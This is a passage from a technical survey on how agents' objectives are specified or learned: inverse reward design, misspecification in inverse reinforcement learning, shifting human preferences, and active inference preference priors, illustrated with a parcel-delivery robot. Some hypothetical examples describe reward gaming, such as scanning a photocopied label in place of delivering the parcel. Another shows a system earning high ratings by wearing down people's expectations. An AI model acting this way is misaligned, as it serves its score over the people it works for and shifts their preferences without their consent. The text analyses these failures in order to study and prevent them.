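Developers of chat assistants apply the same method to text, usually with a KL penalty, and *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) still describes it this way. Learned rewards also serve narrower purposes, such as training ChatGPT's "Nerdy" persona, where the reward led the model to mention goblins.

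### A written reward as evidence

A designer usually writes a reward with particular situations in mind and checks that it works there. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that the agent should therefore treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and as weak evidence about any situation the designer didn't consider. They model a designer whose true reward is $r^*$ as writing the proxy $\tilde r$ with probability

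$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*) \propto \exp\big(\kappa\, \mathbb{E}[\,r^* \mid \tilde r, \tilde M\,]\big)$$

The expectation is the true reward that a robot following $\tilde r$ would earn in $\tilde M$, the environment the designer had in mind. Here $\kappa$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over the true reward.

Suppose the parcel robot's designer rewards barcode scans at the desk and tests the robot in a building with no photocopier. Every scan in that building is also a delivery, so the written reward is equally good evidence for "the designer wants scans" and "the designer wants deliveries". In a new building with a photocopier, scanning a copy of the label is worth 1 under the first reading and 0 under the second. Delivering the parcel is worth 1 under both, so a robot that chooses the plan with the best worst case delivers it.

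Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a target across dirt and grass. The designer's maps contained no lava, but 5% of the terrain on the test maps was lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove through it, while one that inferred a posterior and planned for the worst case mostly went around. The second approach worked even when the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each patch of ground, and the designer had fitted the reward to examples of dirt, grass and target terrain. It worked less well when the reward depended on a classifier that was trained only on those three terrains and sometimes labeled lava as a target.

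Ramachandran and Amir advise optimising the mean reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan for the worst case instead, because using the mean discards the uncertainty they have just inferred. The drawback is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including, in their example, a giant pot of gold. They expect asking the designer follow-up questions to work better.

The method also depends on the candidates including the true reward, or something close to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only rewards that are weighted sums of features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows any set of candidates over which approximate Bayesian inference is feasible, but somebody still has to supply the set. A designer who never thought of the photocopier might also fail to include a reward that distinguishes deliveries from scans.

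### Why behaviour does not identify the objective

Even unlimited observation of a person's choices leaves many rewards that fit them, though some of this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by a combination of three changes: multiplying by a positive number, adding potential-based shaping, and redistributing reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing its expected reward. A robot that can't distinguish such rewards can use any of them without choosing a worse policy in the environment where it observed the person.

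A perfect demonstrator can reveal less than a fallible one. A colleague who always uses the desk shows that the desk is better, but not by how much. If a colleague with a known $\kappa$ of 2 uses the desk 88% of the time, the robot can infer that the desk is better by 1 point. Skalse and Abate note that if people were exactly Boltzmann-rational, enough data would determine the ranking of all policies, whereas optimal behaviour does not. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, likewise find that perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined, and they resolve the problem for demonstrators whose choices are deliberately somewhat random.

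Other ambiguities matter when the environment changes. A colleague who takes every parcel by route 1 may care about delivery or may like a painting on that route. The two explanations predict the same behaviour until somebody moves the painting. Watching people in many different environments can settle such questions if they act optimally.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an ambiguity that observing a person in more environments does not necessarily resolve. The paper splits a person into a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which includes all the person's biases and turns the reward into a policy, so that $p(R) = \pi$. The robot sees only $\pi$. Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward, because for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. One such planner produces $\pi$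 whatever the reward is.

Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and they find that three absurd explanations of any person are about as simple as an explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and is perfectly rational.
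- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always makes the worst possible choice.

Some explanations of human behaviour require little more than a description of the behaviour itself. An explanation that people would accept also has to describe human biases in detail. For example, people offer more for goods after thinking of a high but irrelevant number, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that such an explanation is much longer. They do prove that, given a reasonable programming language, reversing both the reward and the planner gives an explanation of about the same length as the original. The explanation that a colleague wants parcels delivered and usually succeeds is therefore about as simple as the explanation that the colleague wants them lost and usually fails, but a robot that adopted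 the second would lose parcels on purpose.

Nobody would program a robot to take that explanation seriously, which is part of Armstrong and Mindermann's point. People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. One example is the assumption in the Boltzmann formula that people choose better options more often. Preference learning as practised always makes such assumptions, so the result is not an argument against it, but designers can't avoid making them by collecting more data.

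### Errors in the assumed human model

A designer has to assume some model of human choice, and none is exactly right, so the designer needs to know how wrong the model can be before the inferred reward becomes useless. Skalse and Abate (2022) examined which errors in the model still produce a reward with the correct best policy, and which still produce one that ranks all policies correctly.

If the robot assumes that people act optimally, any error in that assumption can lead it to infer the wrong objective. The Boltzmann model tolerates some errors. Given enough data, a robot with the wrong $\kappa$ still ranks policies correctly, as the example of the desk and the locker suggests, because doubling $\kappa$ has the same effect on behaviour as doubling every reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates this result. The danger is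 mainly that a wrong $\kappa$ makes the robot too confident when data is limited. A robot using the Boltzmann model also finds the best policy when people make other kinds of mistakes, as long as they choose the best action in each state more often than any other.

Systematic mistakes can break that condition. A colleague who wants parcels delivered but underestimates how often the door jams may take route 2 on most trips, and the robot will infer that route 2 is better. The robot can also be wrong about which options people have. If visitors can't enter route 1 without a pass, their use of route 2 isn't evidence that they prefer it. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues, who found that errors about the available options can be catastrophic.

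Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, went on to measure how large the errors can get. Their measure of the distance between two rewards is 0 when the rewards rank all policies identically and never exceeds 1. They proved three negative results:

| What the robot gets slightly wrong | Smallest error it can guarantee |
|---|---|
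| The person's policy | None below 1, the maximum |
| The person's discount factor | None below 0.5 |
| How actions change the world | None below 0.5 |

The first result covers any model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann model. The other two results cover nearly every model in use and hold no matter how small the mistake is.

When someone chooses between two options almost equally often, a tiny error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred preference. If a colleague uses the desk 50.1% of the time and the robot estimates 49.9%, the robot infers the opposite preference. This does little harm if the colleague hardly cares, but it could do a lot if the colleague cares greatly and chooses almost at random.

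For the discount factor, the explanation lies in reward shaping. Suppose the robot assumes a discount of $\gamma_1$. Adding the shaping term $\gamma_1\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to a reward would not change the behaviour the robot predicts, so it can't tell from behaviour whether the term belongs there. If the person's discount is really $\gamma_2$, the terms no longer cancel over a trip, and what remains is equivalent to an extra reward of

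$$(\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\,\Phi(s')$$

for each move into $s'$. With $\gamma_1 = 0.95$, $\gamma_2 = 0.94$ and a potential of 500 at the window on route 2, the extra reward for passing the window is 5, or five times the reward for a delivery. Because the potential can be as large as one likes, no difference between the discounts is small enough to be safe.

These are worst cases. A learning program with a prior that favours small or sparse rewards would be unlikely to assign a window a potential of 500. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the candidate rewards might avoid some of the negative results, although the restricted set would still have to contain the true reward. Their theorems don't establish how large the error is in typical applications, but they do show that a nearly correct model doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate recommend examining the learned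 reward directly and combining demonstrations with other kinds of evidence.

### Preferences that change

The methods described so far assume that a person's preferences are fixed and already formed. Kanwal and Tran object that preferences are layered, change over time, and form partly through interaction, including with the AI system learning them. A person's momentary wants can conflict with their longer-term goals or their values, and it is unclear which of these a reward model should represent. The wording of a question can also affect the answer. For example, people judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate.

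The system's own influence is the more serious problem, because it lets the agent earn a high score by changing what people expect. Suppose the parcel robot learns from staff ratings and starts leaving every parcel in a locker. Ratings fall at first, then recover as people stop expecting desk deliveries. The robot's ratings are then as high as those of a robot that learned to do what people originally wanted.

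Kanwal and Tran support the objection with evidence from social media. In an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, changing what appeared in people's feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. In a randomised study before the 2018 US election, people who deactivated Facebook became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. These studies show that such systems can influence people, but emotions and polarisation are only indirect evidence about preferences. Kanwal and Tran also cite research finding that making a choice changes a person's preferences mostly when those preferences were already weak or uncertain.

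A preference-learning system can treat changing preferences as one more hidden quantity to estimate. Instead of a fixed reward, the robot can keep a running estimate of the person's current preferences and model how its own actions change them. Kanwal and Tran's own proposal does this by adding preferences, $\theta_t$, to the state, and the system still estimates a reward from behaviour, feedback and language. Their objection is therefore to treating preferences as fixed, and does not count against inferring them.

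Estimating how preferences change does not settle which preferences the system should serve. Kanwal and Tran describe a model by Carroll and colleagues in which inverse reinforcement learning favours the preferences people had when they gave their demonstrations, while training on human feedback favours how they judge the results afterwards. Carroll and colleagues considered a cautious rule that accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every reward the person might come to have. Doing nothing always passes this test, and Kanwal and Tran expect the rule would often recommend it.

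They propose limiting the system's influence instead. Let $\pi_0$ be a baseline policy, such as minimal intervention or, for a teaching system, what a human tutor would do. The designer then sets a budget $B$ for how far the system's policy $\pi$ may move people's preferences from where the baseline would have taken them:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le B$$

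where $d$ is a measure of distance between preferences. A second limit applies to the change at each step. The robot that wore down its colleagues' expectations would probably exceed a small budget, however good its ratings became.

The proposal is a sketch without experiments. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention works badly for someone with an addiction, whose preferences may already be on a harmful course. They also suggest that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a robot that only carries parcels may need only a fixed reward. For a system that people talk to every day, the designer still has to make the hardest choices, including what $B$ and $\pi_0$ should be, and data about how preferences change cannot determine which changes are acceptable.

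## Writing a prior over what the agent expects to observe

To build an active inference agent, a designer needs a preference prior and a model of how the world works. The agent uses the model to estimate what state it is in and to forecast where each plan would lead. The designer has to decide how strongly to favour each outcome, which variables the preferences cover, and whether the preferences change over time, but doesn't have to score outcomes or model anyone's choices.

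### The parts of the model

When there are finitely many states and observations, the specification is a set of probability tables. *Simulating Emotions* sets out the usual letters for them:

- $A$ gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state.
- $B$ gives the probability of each next state from each current state, with a separate table for every action.
- $C$ is the preference prior.
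- $D$ gives the agent's beliefs about the initial state.

Some models add a table $E$ for habits, which makes frequently repeated action sequences more likely.

For the parcel robot, $D$ might give a 70% chance that the door on route 2 works today and a 30% chance that it jams. In $B$, route 1 always puts the parcel on the desk, and route 2 does so only if the door works. The observation is whether a scanner at the desk beeps. $A$ might give a 90% chance of a beep when the parcel is there and a 10% chance when it isn't, since the scanner sometimes misreads other labels. The designer then sets $C$ to 0.95 for a beep and 0.05 for silence.

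The tables get large even for simple tasks. *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry* describes a maze with a middle, two arms, and a spot with a cue that shows which arm probably holds a reward. This task needs an $A$ with seven observations and eight states, and four versions of $B$. A designer who can't fill in $A$ or $B$ can let the agent learn them from experience.

### Perception

Bayes' rule gives the correct belief about the hidden state, but with many states it often takes too long to compute. An active inference agent instead keeps an approximate belief, $Q(s)$, and adjusts it to minimise variational free energy:

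$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(s) \,\|\, P(s)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{Q(s)}\big[\ln P(o \mid s)\big]$$

The first term, complexity, measures how far the belief has moved from the prior. The second, accuracy, measures how well the belief accounts for the observation.

Suppose the robot takes route 2 and hears no beep. If it kept its prior belief of 0.7 that the parcel is on the desk, complexity would be zero and the free energy would be 1.64 nats. Lowering the belief to 0.21 adds 0.52 nats of complexity but improves accuracy by more, so the free energy falls to its minimum of 1.08. Bayes' rule also gives a belief of 0.21. The minimum equals the surprise of hearing nothing, $-\ln 0.34$. Variational free energy can never fall below the surprise, so an agent that minimises free energy approximates the correct posterior. This calculation does not use $C$.

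### Planning

Variational free energy requires an observation, and a plan's observations haven't happened yet. The agent therefore scores plans by expected free energy. For an action sequence $\pi$, one common definition is

$$G(\pi) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(o \mid \pi) \,\|\, C(o)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid \pi)}\big[H[P(o \mid s)]\big]$$

Here $Q(s \mid \pi)$ and $Q(o \mid \pi)$ are the agent's forecasts of states and observations. The first term is risk, the divergence of the forecast from the preference prior. The second term is ambiguity, which is measured using entropy $H$, the average surprise of a distribution. Ambiguity is high when a plan leads to states in which the agent can't reliably predict what it will observe.

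The same quantity can be written as

$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid \pi)}\big[\ln C(o)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid \pi)}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(s \mid o, \pi) \,\|\, Q(s \mid \pi)\big)\big]$$

The first expectation is pragmatic value, which is higher when the agent expects observations that $C$ favours. The second is information gain, the amount by which the agent expects the observation to change its belief about the state. For the parcel robot, in nats:

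| | Route 1 | Route 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| Ambiguity | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pragmatic value | −0.35 | −1.05 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0.32 |
| Expected free energy | 0.35 | 0.74 |

The bottom row is the sum of risk and ambiguity. Apart from rounding, it also equals the negative of the sum of pragmatic value and information gain. Route 1 has the lower score. The two routes have equal ambiguity because the scanner is equally unreliable whether or not the parcel is there. If one route led to a desk whose scanner beeped at random half the time, that route's ambiguity would be 0.69.

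Route 2 gets credit for information because the robot can't be sure the parcel will arrive, and the scanner helps it find out. That information is useless here, since route 1 would have left nothing to find out. In the maze, information is valuable because an agent that enters the wrong arm can't leave. Visiting the cue earns no reward but scores well on information gain.

Agents that are still learning $A$ or $B$ use a third term, novelty. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) describes it as favouring states and observations that are informative about the model's parameters. A robot that had rarely tried route 2 would therefore have a reason to try it.

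*Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) points out that the score $G$ evaluates fixed action sequences, so in the maze it does not represent a plan to go left after one cue and right after the other. An agent can partly make up for this by replanning after each observation. Another remedy is sophisticated inference, which evaluates each future step using the beliefs the agent would hold by then (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, 2022).

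The agent usually chooses an action sequence with probability proportional to $e^{-\zeta G}$, where $\zeta$ is a precision parameter. Route 1 has the better score, but the robot takes it only 60% of the time when $\zeta = 1$, compared with 98% when $\zeta = 10$. A designer who has chosen $C$ carefully can therefore get an unreliable robot by setting $\zeta$ too low.

### Choosing the preference prior

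A designer can put preferences on observations or on states. Mazzaglia and colleagues note that preferences over observations need only snapshots of the world as it should be, such as a photograph of a parcel on a desk. However, an agent may struggle to match a detailed image, and many different situations can produce the same observation. In the interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Daniel Filan raises the second problem by asking why someone whose brain predicts the sight of a hand holding a cup doesn't just look at a picture of one. Kulveit replies that convincing fakes are rare, and that people might fall into such traps more often if fakes were easy to make. In the parcel robot's case, the photocopied label is an easy fake to make.

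Preferences over states avoid this problem if the model represents the right states. But if an agent learns its own states with a neural network, they may not correspond to anything a designer can recognise, so there may be no "parcel on the desk" state to put in $C$.

The designer also chooses how concentrated $C$ should be. A hard goal puts nearly all the probability on one outcome, and a soft goal spreads it out. Suppose the designer puts $C$ on the state of the parcel instead of the beep. If "delivered" has a probability of 0.95, the risk is 0.05 for route 1 and 0.32 for route 2. If the probability is 0.8, the risk is 0.22 for route 1 and 0.03 for route 2, so the robot chooses the faulty door. This happens because a probability of 0.8 means that one parcel in five is expected to go missing, and route 2's failure rate is closer to that than route 1's rate of zero. The two routes have equal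 risk when the probability of "delivered" is about 0.88.

A perfectly hard goal, which assigns zero probability to "not delivered", makes the risk infinite for every plan that might fail. A robot would then rate a route that fails 1% of the time as equally risky as one that fails 60% of the time. In practice, a hard goal therefore assigns a small probability to every other outcome.

The designer can use one $C$ throughout or a different one for each time step. Torresan and colleagues call the second option goal shaping, and compare it to reward shaping. The robot's $C$ might favour the first junction at step one, the second junction at step two, and the desk at step three. Goal shaping gives the agent more guidance, but the designer must know a good path in advance.

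### Four kinds of prior on a small grid

Torresan and colleagues tested these last two choices together. Their simulated agents started in the top left corner of a 3 by 3 grid and had to reach the bottom right. The agents could see where they were, but they had to learn what each action did, and they had no record of their past actions. Each episode lasted five steps, which allowed four moves, and only six of the 256 possible four-move sequences reach the goal. The researchers trained 10 agents with each kind of prior for 200 episodes.

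| Preference prior | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard, with intermediate targets | All agents reached the goal in every episode from the 8th onwards |
| Soft, with intermediate targets | Slower to learn, with occasional failures after the main learning phase |
| Soft, one fixed prior | Slower still, with a sharp drop near episode 50; on the goal square 15% of the time |
| Hard, one fixed prior | Similar, with a smaller drop; on the goal square 14.2% of the time |

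An agent needed all four moves to reach the goal square, so it could spend at most 20% of its time there. The difference between 15% and 14.2% is therefore small, and with 10 agents of each kind it may be due to chance. The advantage of intermediate targets was much larger.

The agents with targets also learned less about the grid. They settled on one path and repeated it, while the agents without targets eventually found all six. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the wider knowledge might help if something blocked a path, but they didn't test this.

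The agents with one fixed prior did worse partly because of how KL divergence treats uncertainty. Suppose $C$ gives the goal square 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. If an agent is certain that a step will put it on a particular non-goal square, the risk for that step is 4.6. If it is completely unsure and spreads its forecast evenly over the grid, the risk is only 1.9. A familiar sequence that reaches the goal passes through three other squares first, so its total risk is about 13.9. A sequence of the same length that the agent has never tried has a total risk of about 7.6, even if it leads nowhere useful.

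With a target for each step, a familiar sequence that hits every target has a total risk of only 0.3, and the problem disappears. Torresan and colleagues also found that soft goals reduced it. Without targets, the agents still often reached the goal because they added up the probabilities of all the sequences that began with each action and took the action with the highest total, rather than following the single best-scoring sequence. The preference for untried sequences also helped, because it led agents to try them and learn where they went. But rating an unknown move as safer than a known one would be a serious flaw in a robot near a staircase.

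### Definitions that do not agree

Papers on active inference use several formulas for expected free energy, often as if they were interchangeable. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) examines four of them. The two used for the parcel robot are equal. One is risk over observations plus ambiguity, and the other is the negative sum of pragmatic value and information gain. The third replaces risk over observations with risk over states, the divergence of the forecast states from the preferred ones. It gives a score at least as high as the first two, and usually higher. The fourth, which combines an entropy with an "expected energy", equals the third.

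Champion and colleagues found no fully satisfactory definition. The version with risk over states can be derived from the assumption that the agent aims to make its forecast match its preferences, but only two of the four formulas follow from it. Starting with risk over observations recovers all four, two of them only as upper bounds, but nobody has rigorously justified that starting point. The four formulas coincide when each state produces a distinct observation, so that the agent can always tell which state it is in.

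Champion and colleagues leave open whether the choice affects behaviour, but in the parcel example it can. Suppose the designer gives "parcel on the desk" a probability of 0.87. With a scanner that is right 90% of the time, this implies a probability of about 0.80 for a beep. Calculated over states, the risk is 0.14 for route 1 and 0.10 for route 2, so the robot takes route 2. Calculated over observations, the risks are 0.04 and 0.05, so it takes route 1. Ambiguity is the same for both routes, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The robot's choice therefore depends on which formula the software uses, even though the designer's preferences are the same.

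Moving from states to observations, as in that example, always works. Moving in the other direction may not. If $C_s$ is the prior over states and $C_o$ the prior over observations, consistency requires

$$C_o = A\,C_s$$

Champion and colleagues give an example with two states and two observations, in which the first observation has a probability of 0.6 in the first state and 0.4 in the second. A designer who wants the first observation 80% of the time would need to give the first state a probability of 2 and the second a probability of −1, so no valid distribution over the states can produce that result.

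The parcel robot's original $C$ has the same defect. Its scanner beeps between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on how many parcels arrive, so no distribution over states produces a beep 95% of the time. The robot can still plan with a $C$ of 0.95, as it did in the table of expected free energies, because that calculation uses only preferences over observations. The conflict matters if the designer also wants preferences over states or wants to switch to a formula that uses them. Champion and colleagues consider preferences over states safer for this reason, but accept that preferences over observations are often more practical.

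### The dark room

Active inference grew out of the free energy principle, the theory that living things act to minimise free energy and so avoid surprising observations. A common objection is that they should then find a dark room and stay there, since nothing surprising would happen. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a book review, quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith making this objection and replies that surprise is always relative to a model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* similarly answers that an animal's model includes expectations, some of them innate, about food, water and safety, so the animal would find a long stay in a dark room highly surprising. According to *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, a bat might not find such a stay surprising.

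In a designed agent, $C$ serves this purpose. If the parcel robot stays in the mail room, it knows exactly what will happen, but the parcel won't arrive. When $C$ assigns delivery a probability of 0.95, staying has a risk of 3.0, compared with 0.05 for route 1.

*Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) offers another reply, that an agent that minimises expected free energy will explore and so leave dark rooms. Suppose the parcel robot's $C$ is indifferent, with 0.5 on delivery and 0.5 on failure. Staying and route 1 then both have a risk of 0.69, and route 2 has a risk of 0.08. Curiosity gets the robot out of the mail room, but it isn't enough to get the parcel delivered, because the robot chooses the route with the most varied outcomes, which leads to the door that sometimes jams.

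A badly chosen $C$ can bring the problem back. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes an agent whose preference prior favoured transitions that its model already predicted with confidence. If the agent had minimised expected free energy in the usual way, it would have chosen the actions from which it would learn least. The proposed remedy is to change the scaling parameter that controls how expected free energy affects the choice of action.

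The objection has more force against the free energy principle as a theory of people. Most people would leave the room even if it also supplied food, water and warmth, and the theory's proponents have to posit further expectations to explain why. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, treat goals as predictions that people hold with high precision, some innate and others acquired through habit or from parents and peers. Such predictions could explain almost any behaviour, so the account risks the same circularity that Sajid and colleagues see in explanations by reward. A designer who writes $C$ in advance avoids this circularity, but has to supply the goal, because minimising free energy does not produce one.

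### Predictions and desires

Steven Byrnes makes a broader complaint in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*. He accepts that the human cortex predicts its sensory inputs and learns from its errors, but he objects to extending the word "prediction" to everything that regulates itself. For example, one can describe a thermostat as "predicting" a constant temperature and making the prediction come true by turning on a heater when the room gets cold. Byrnes thinks this description makes thermostats harder to understand. An engineer who thinks in terms of feedback can easily work out what happens if the thermostat's spring is sticky, or if two thermostats have to agree before the heater comes on, while someone who thinks in terms of predictions probably can't. The description also hides the difference between a thermostat and a weather-forecasting computer, which does make predictions.

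He adds that learning to predict and learning to act require different algorithms, because an observation shows what the prediction should have been, but a bad outcome doesn't show which action would have worked. In December 2024 he added that people can obviously want things they don't expect and expect things they don't want, and that this seems "deeply incompatible with the very foundation of Active Inference theory".

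*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, from March 2023, answers the earlier points. It argues that perception exists to guide action, so the two are worth studying as one system even if they use separate algorithms. It describes goals as "just beliefs about the future". It also distinguishes the free energy principle, which it says concerns only beliefs about the present, from active inference, which it says adds preferences about the future as a separate assumption. A commenter in a related discussion, *I don’t get it, what does FEP/Active Inference give you for understanding the DishBrain experiment*, points out that "belief" in this literature is a technical term for a probability distribution, and doesn't have to mean that the agent thinks something is true.

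This answers the complaint about wanting and expecting only if the agent keeps its forecasts separate from $C$, as the parcel robot does. The robot also uses different calculations for perception and planning, as Byrnes thinks it should. Several authors separate forecasts from preferences in their notation. Champion and colleagues distinguish a forecast distribution from a target distribution and insist that preferences are not part of the agent's model of the world. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) likewise uses one model for predictions and another for preferences.

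Other presentations blur the line. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* allows an "optimism bias" in the agent's model, which scores preferred sensations as more likely. Champion and colleagues quote a 2019 paper that equates the preference prior with the probability the agent's own model gives to its observations. Byrnes's complaint is fair against an agent built that way. If the robot multiplied its forecast for route 2 by its preferences and rescaled the result, it would get

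$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.95}{0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.05} = 0.98$$

and would expect the faulty door to work almost every time. A similar problem can arise in planning as inference, where the agent assumes that it will reach its goal and infers which actions it must have taken. According to *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (2026), this produces optimistic plans if the agent is free to revise its beliefs about how the world responds to its actions.

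Kulveit thinks human brains do mix the two. He told Filan that the theory predicts some wishful thinking by default, and that this could explain many of the biases psychologists have found. If he is right, the mixing is evidence for active inference as an account of people, but it would still be a fault in a robot. A designer can test for it by changing $C$ and checking that the robot's forecast for route 2 stays at 70%.

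## Learning the prior from behaviour

A designer who can't write a good preference prior can have the agent learn one from an expert's behaviour or its own. The agent then tries to bring about the outcomes that occurred often, which makes sense only if they occurred because somebody wanted them.

### Learning from an expert

Shin and colleagues start from a link between active inference and reinforcement learning. With its sign reversed, expected free energy plays the same role as the total reward an agent can expect from a state. They therefore fit $C$ to an expert's demonstrations and give the agent, at each step, the reward

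$$r_t = -G_t$$

where $G_t$ is the expected free energy of that step, calculated with the fitted $C$. The agent can then learn by ordinary reinforcement learning. They present their experiments as evidence that such rewards can work, which is a modest claim.

Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, fitting $C$ to outcomes needs no model of how reliably the expert chooses and no record of the expert's actions. But outcomes also reflect the expert's mistakes and bad luck.

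Suppose a careless colleague takes route 1 on 55% of trips and route 2 on the rest, so that 86.5% of parcels arrive. Because the colleague slightly favours route 1, which is more reliable, a robot that infers a reward with the Boltzmann formula assigns delivery a positive reward and takes route 1 every time. A robot that fits $C$ to the outcomes gives "delivered" a probability of 0.865. The risk is then 0.15 for route 1 and 0.09 for route 2, so it always takes route 2 and delivers 70% of parcels, fewer than the colleague did. The designer could avoid this by fitting $C$ only to successful trips, but would then have to define success.

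In longer tasks, a single $C$ fitted to every moment can also favour the wrong place. An expert carrying a parcel to a desk spends most of the trip in the corridor, so $C$ would favour the corridor over the desk. The robot can instead learn what the expert tends to see next from each point on the way. This resembles using the intermediate targets that Torresan and colleagues tested, except that the expert supplies the path.

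### Reproducing acceptable behaviour

One reply to Byrnes's criticism of the free energy principle proposed a safety method based on matching people's behaviour. It starts from the worry that an agent rewarded for ending world hunger might do so by killing everyone. Instead of writing a reward, the designer records what people do in some area of work and what results, keeping to behaviour that is acceptable, though perhaps not the best possible. The designer then trains an agent to reproduce that distribution of actions and outcomes. Leaving out hidden states, the agent minimises

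$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(o,a) \,\|\, P_H(o,a)\big)$$

where $P_H$ is the human distribution and $Q$ is the agent's own. If the designer wants some outcomes to occur more often, a second agent can aim for the improved outcomes while keeping people's distribution of actions.

A $C$ that includes actions is better than one that covers only outcomes. A robot that prefers beeps from the scanner values a photocopied label as much as a parcel. But if $P_H$ gives photocopying a probability of one in a thousand, a robot that photocopies every label has a divergence of 6.9 nats, far more than one that delivers parcels roughly as people do. The method therefore discourages an agent from regularly using drastic means to reach an ordinary end.

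It gives much weaker protection against rare disasters, because the divergence measures how unusual an action is, not how much harm it does. Suppose people knock someone down the stairs on one trip in a million, and the robot does so on one trip in a thousand. This adds about 0.006 nats to the divergence. If people take route 1 on 80% of trips and the robot takes it on 85%, that adds 0.008 nats, so the objective penalises slightly greater use of the reliable route more heavily. The designer could rule out knocking people down the stairs by setting its prior probability to zero, which would make the divergence infinite. But doing the same for everything missing from the records would also rule out harmless actions that nobody happened to record.

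An agent that matches people's behaviour also copies their errors, as a pretrained language model copies errors in the text people have written. Colleagues who take route 2 on 20% of trips lose 6% of parcels, and a robot that reproduces their behaviour exactly also loses 6%. The second agent could deliver everything by saving route 2 for days when the door works, but only if it can tell when the door is jammed. Otherwise, keeping route 2 at 20% of trips still loses 6% of parcels. The proposal's author accepted that some distributions of outcomes are unreachable, and suggested changing the target slightly, retraining, and repeating.

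The robot also matches people's behaviour only on average. Suppose colleagues leave 80% of parcels on desks and put the other 20% in lockers because the recipients are away. A robot that chose lockers at random for 20% of parcels would match these frequencies but leave many parcels on the desks of absent people. To prevent this, the designer has to record what people do in each kind of situation, which takes far more data.

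### Situations nobody demonstrated

Byrnes replied that he would welcome AI that follows human norms and can still do research at a human level, but he doubted that anyone could obtain the necessary distribution. Most human actions, such as recalling a memory or deciding what to think about, are invisible. Even when a movement is visible, it can be hard to tell whether the person made it deliberately or was moved by a jostle or a gust of wind. He also objected that most of the outcomes people would want from very capable AI, such as a new invention, have never happened, so no record of them exists.

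The first two objections matter less for a parcel robot, whose task consists of a few visible actions. The third applies to any agent that has to do something new. If builders open a third route, the records of what colleagues did give that route no probability, but the robot can still plan with a $C$ over outcomes, as it could with an inferred reward.

*Optimizing Neurorobot Policy under Limited Demonstration Data through Preference Regret* (Nguyen, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how small errors accumulate when a robot copies an expert's actions. Even in a familiar task, a slightly wrong movement can put the robot in a situation that no demonstration covers, and its next movement is then likely to be worse. A robot that has learned which states to prefer can plan its way back to them if its model of the world is still accurate where it has ended up.

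### Counting the agent's own experience

An agent with no expert to observe can learn $C$ from its own history. The usual method represents the agent's uncertainty about $C$ with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over probability distributions. It has one parameter $d_i$ for each outcome, and the parameters work like counts. After the agent observes outcome $i$, the update is

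$$d_i \leftarrow d_i + \alpha, \qquad C_i = \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}$$

where $\alpha$ is a learning rate and $C_i$ is the average probability of outcome $i$. If every count starts at 1, the agent begins with no preference. The same arithmetic is a standard way to estimate how often something happens, and would be a sensible way for the parcel robot to learn how reliable route 2 is. Used for $C$, it turns a record of what has happened into a goal.

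Suppose the parcel robot knows how reliable both routes are and learns $C$ with $\alpha = 1$. Counting only risk, its choices depend on its early luck:

| Trips so far | $C$ for "delivered" | Risk, route 1 | Risk, route 2 | Risk, staying put |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| 7 deliveries, 3 failures | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 1.10 |
| 7 deliveries, no failures | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 2.20 |
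| 2 failures | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.45 | 0.29 |

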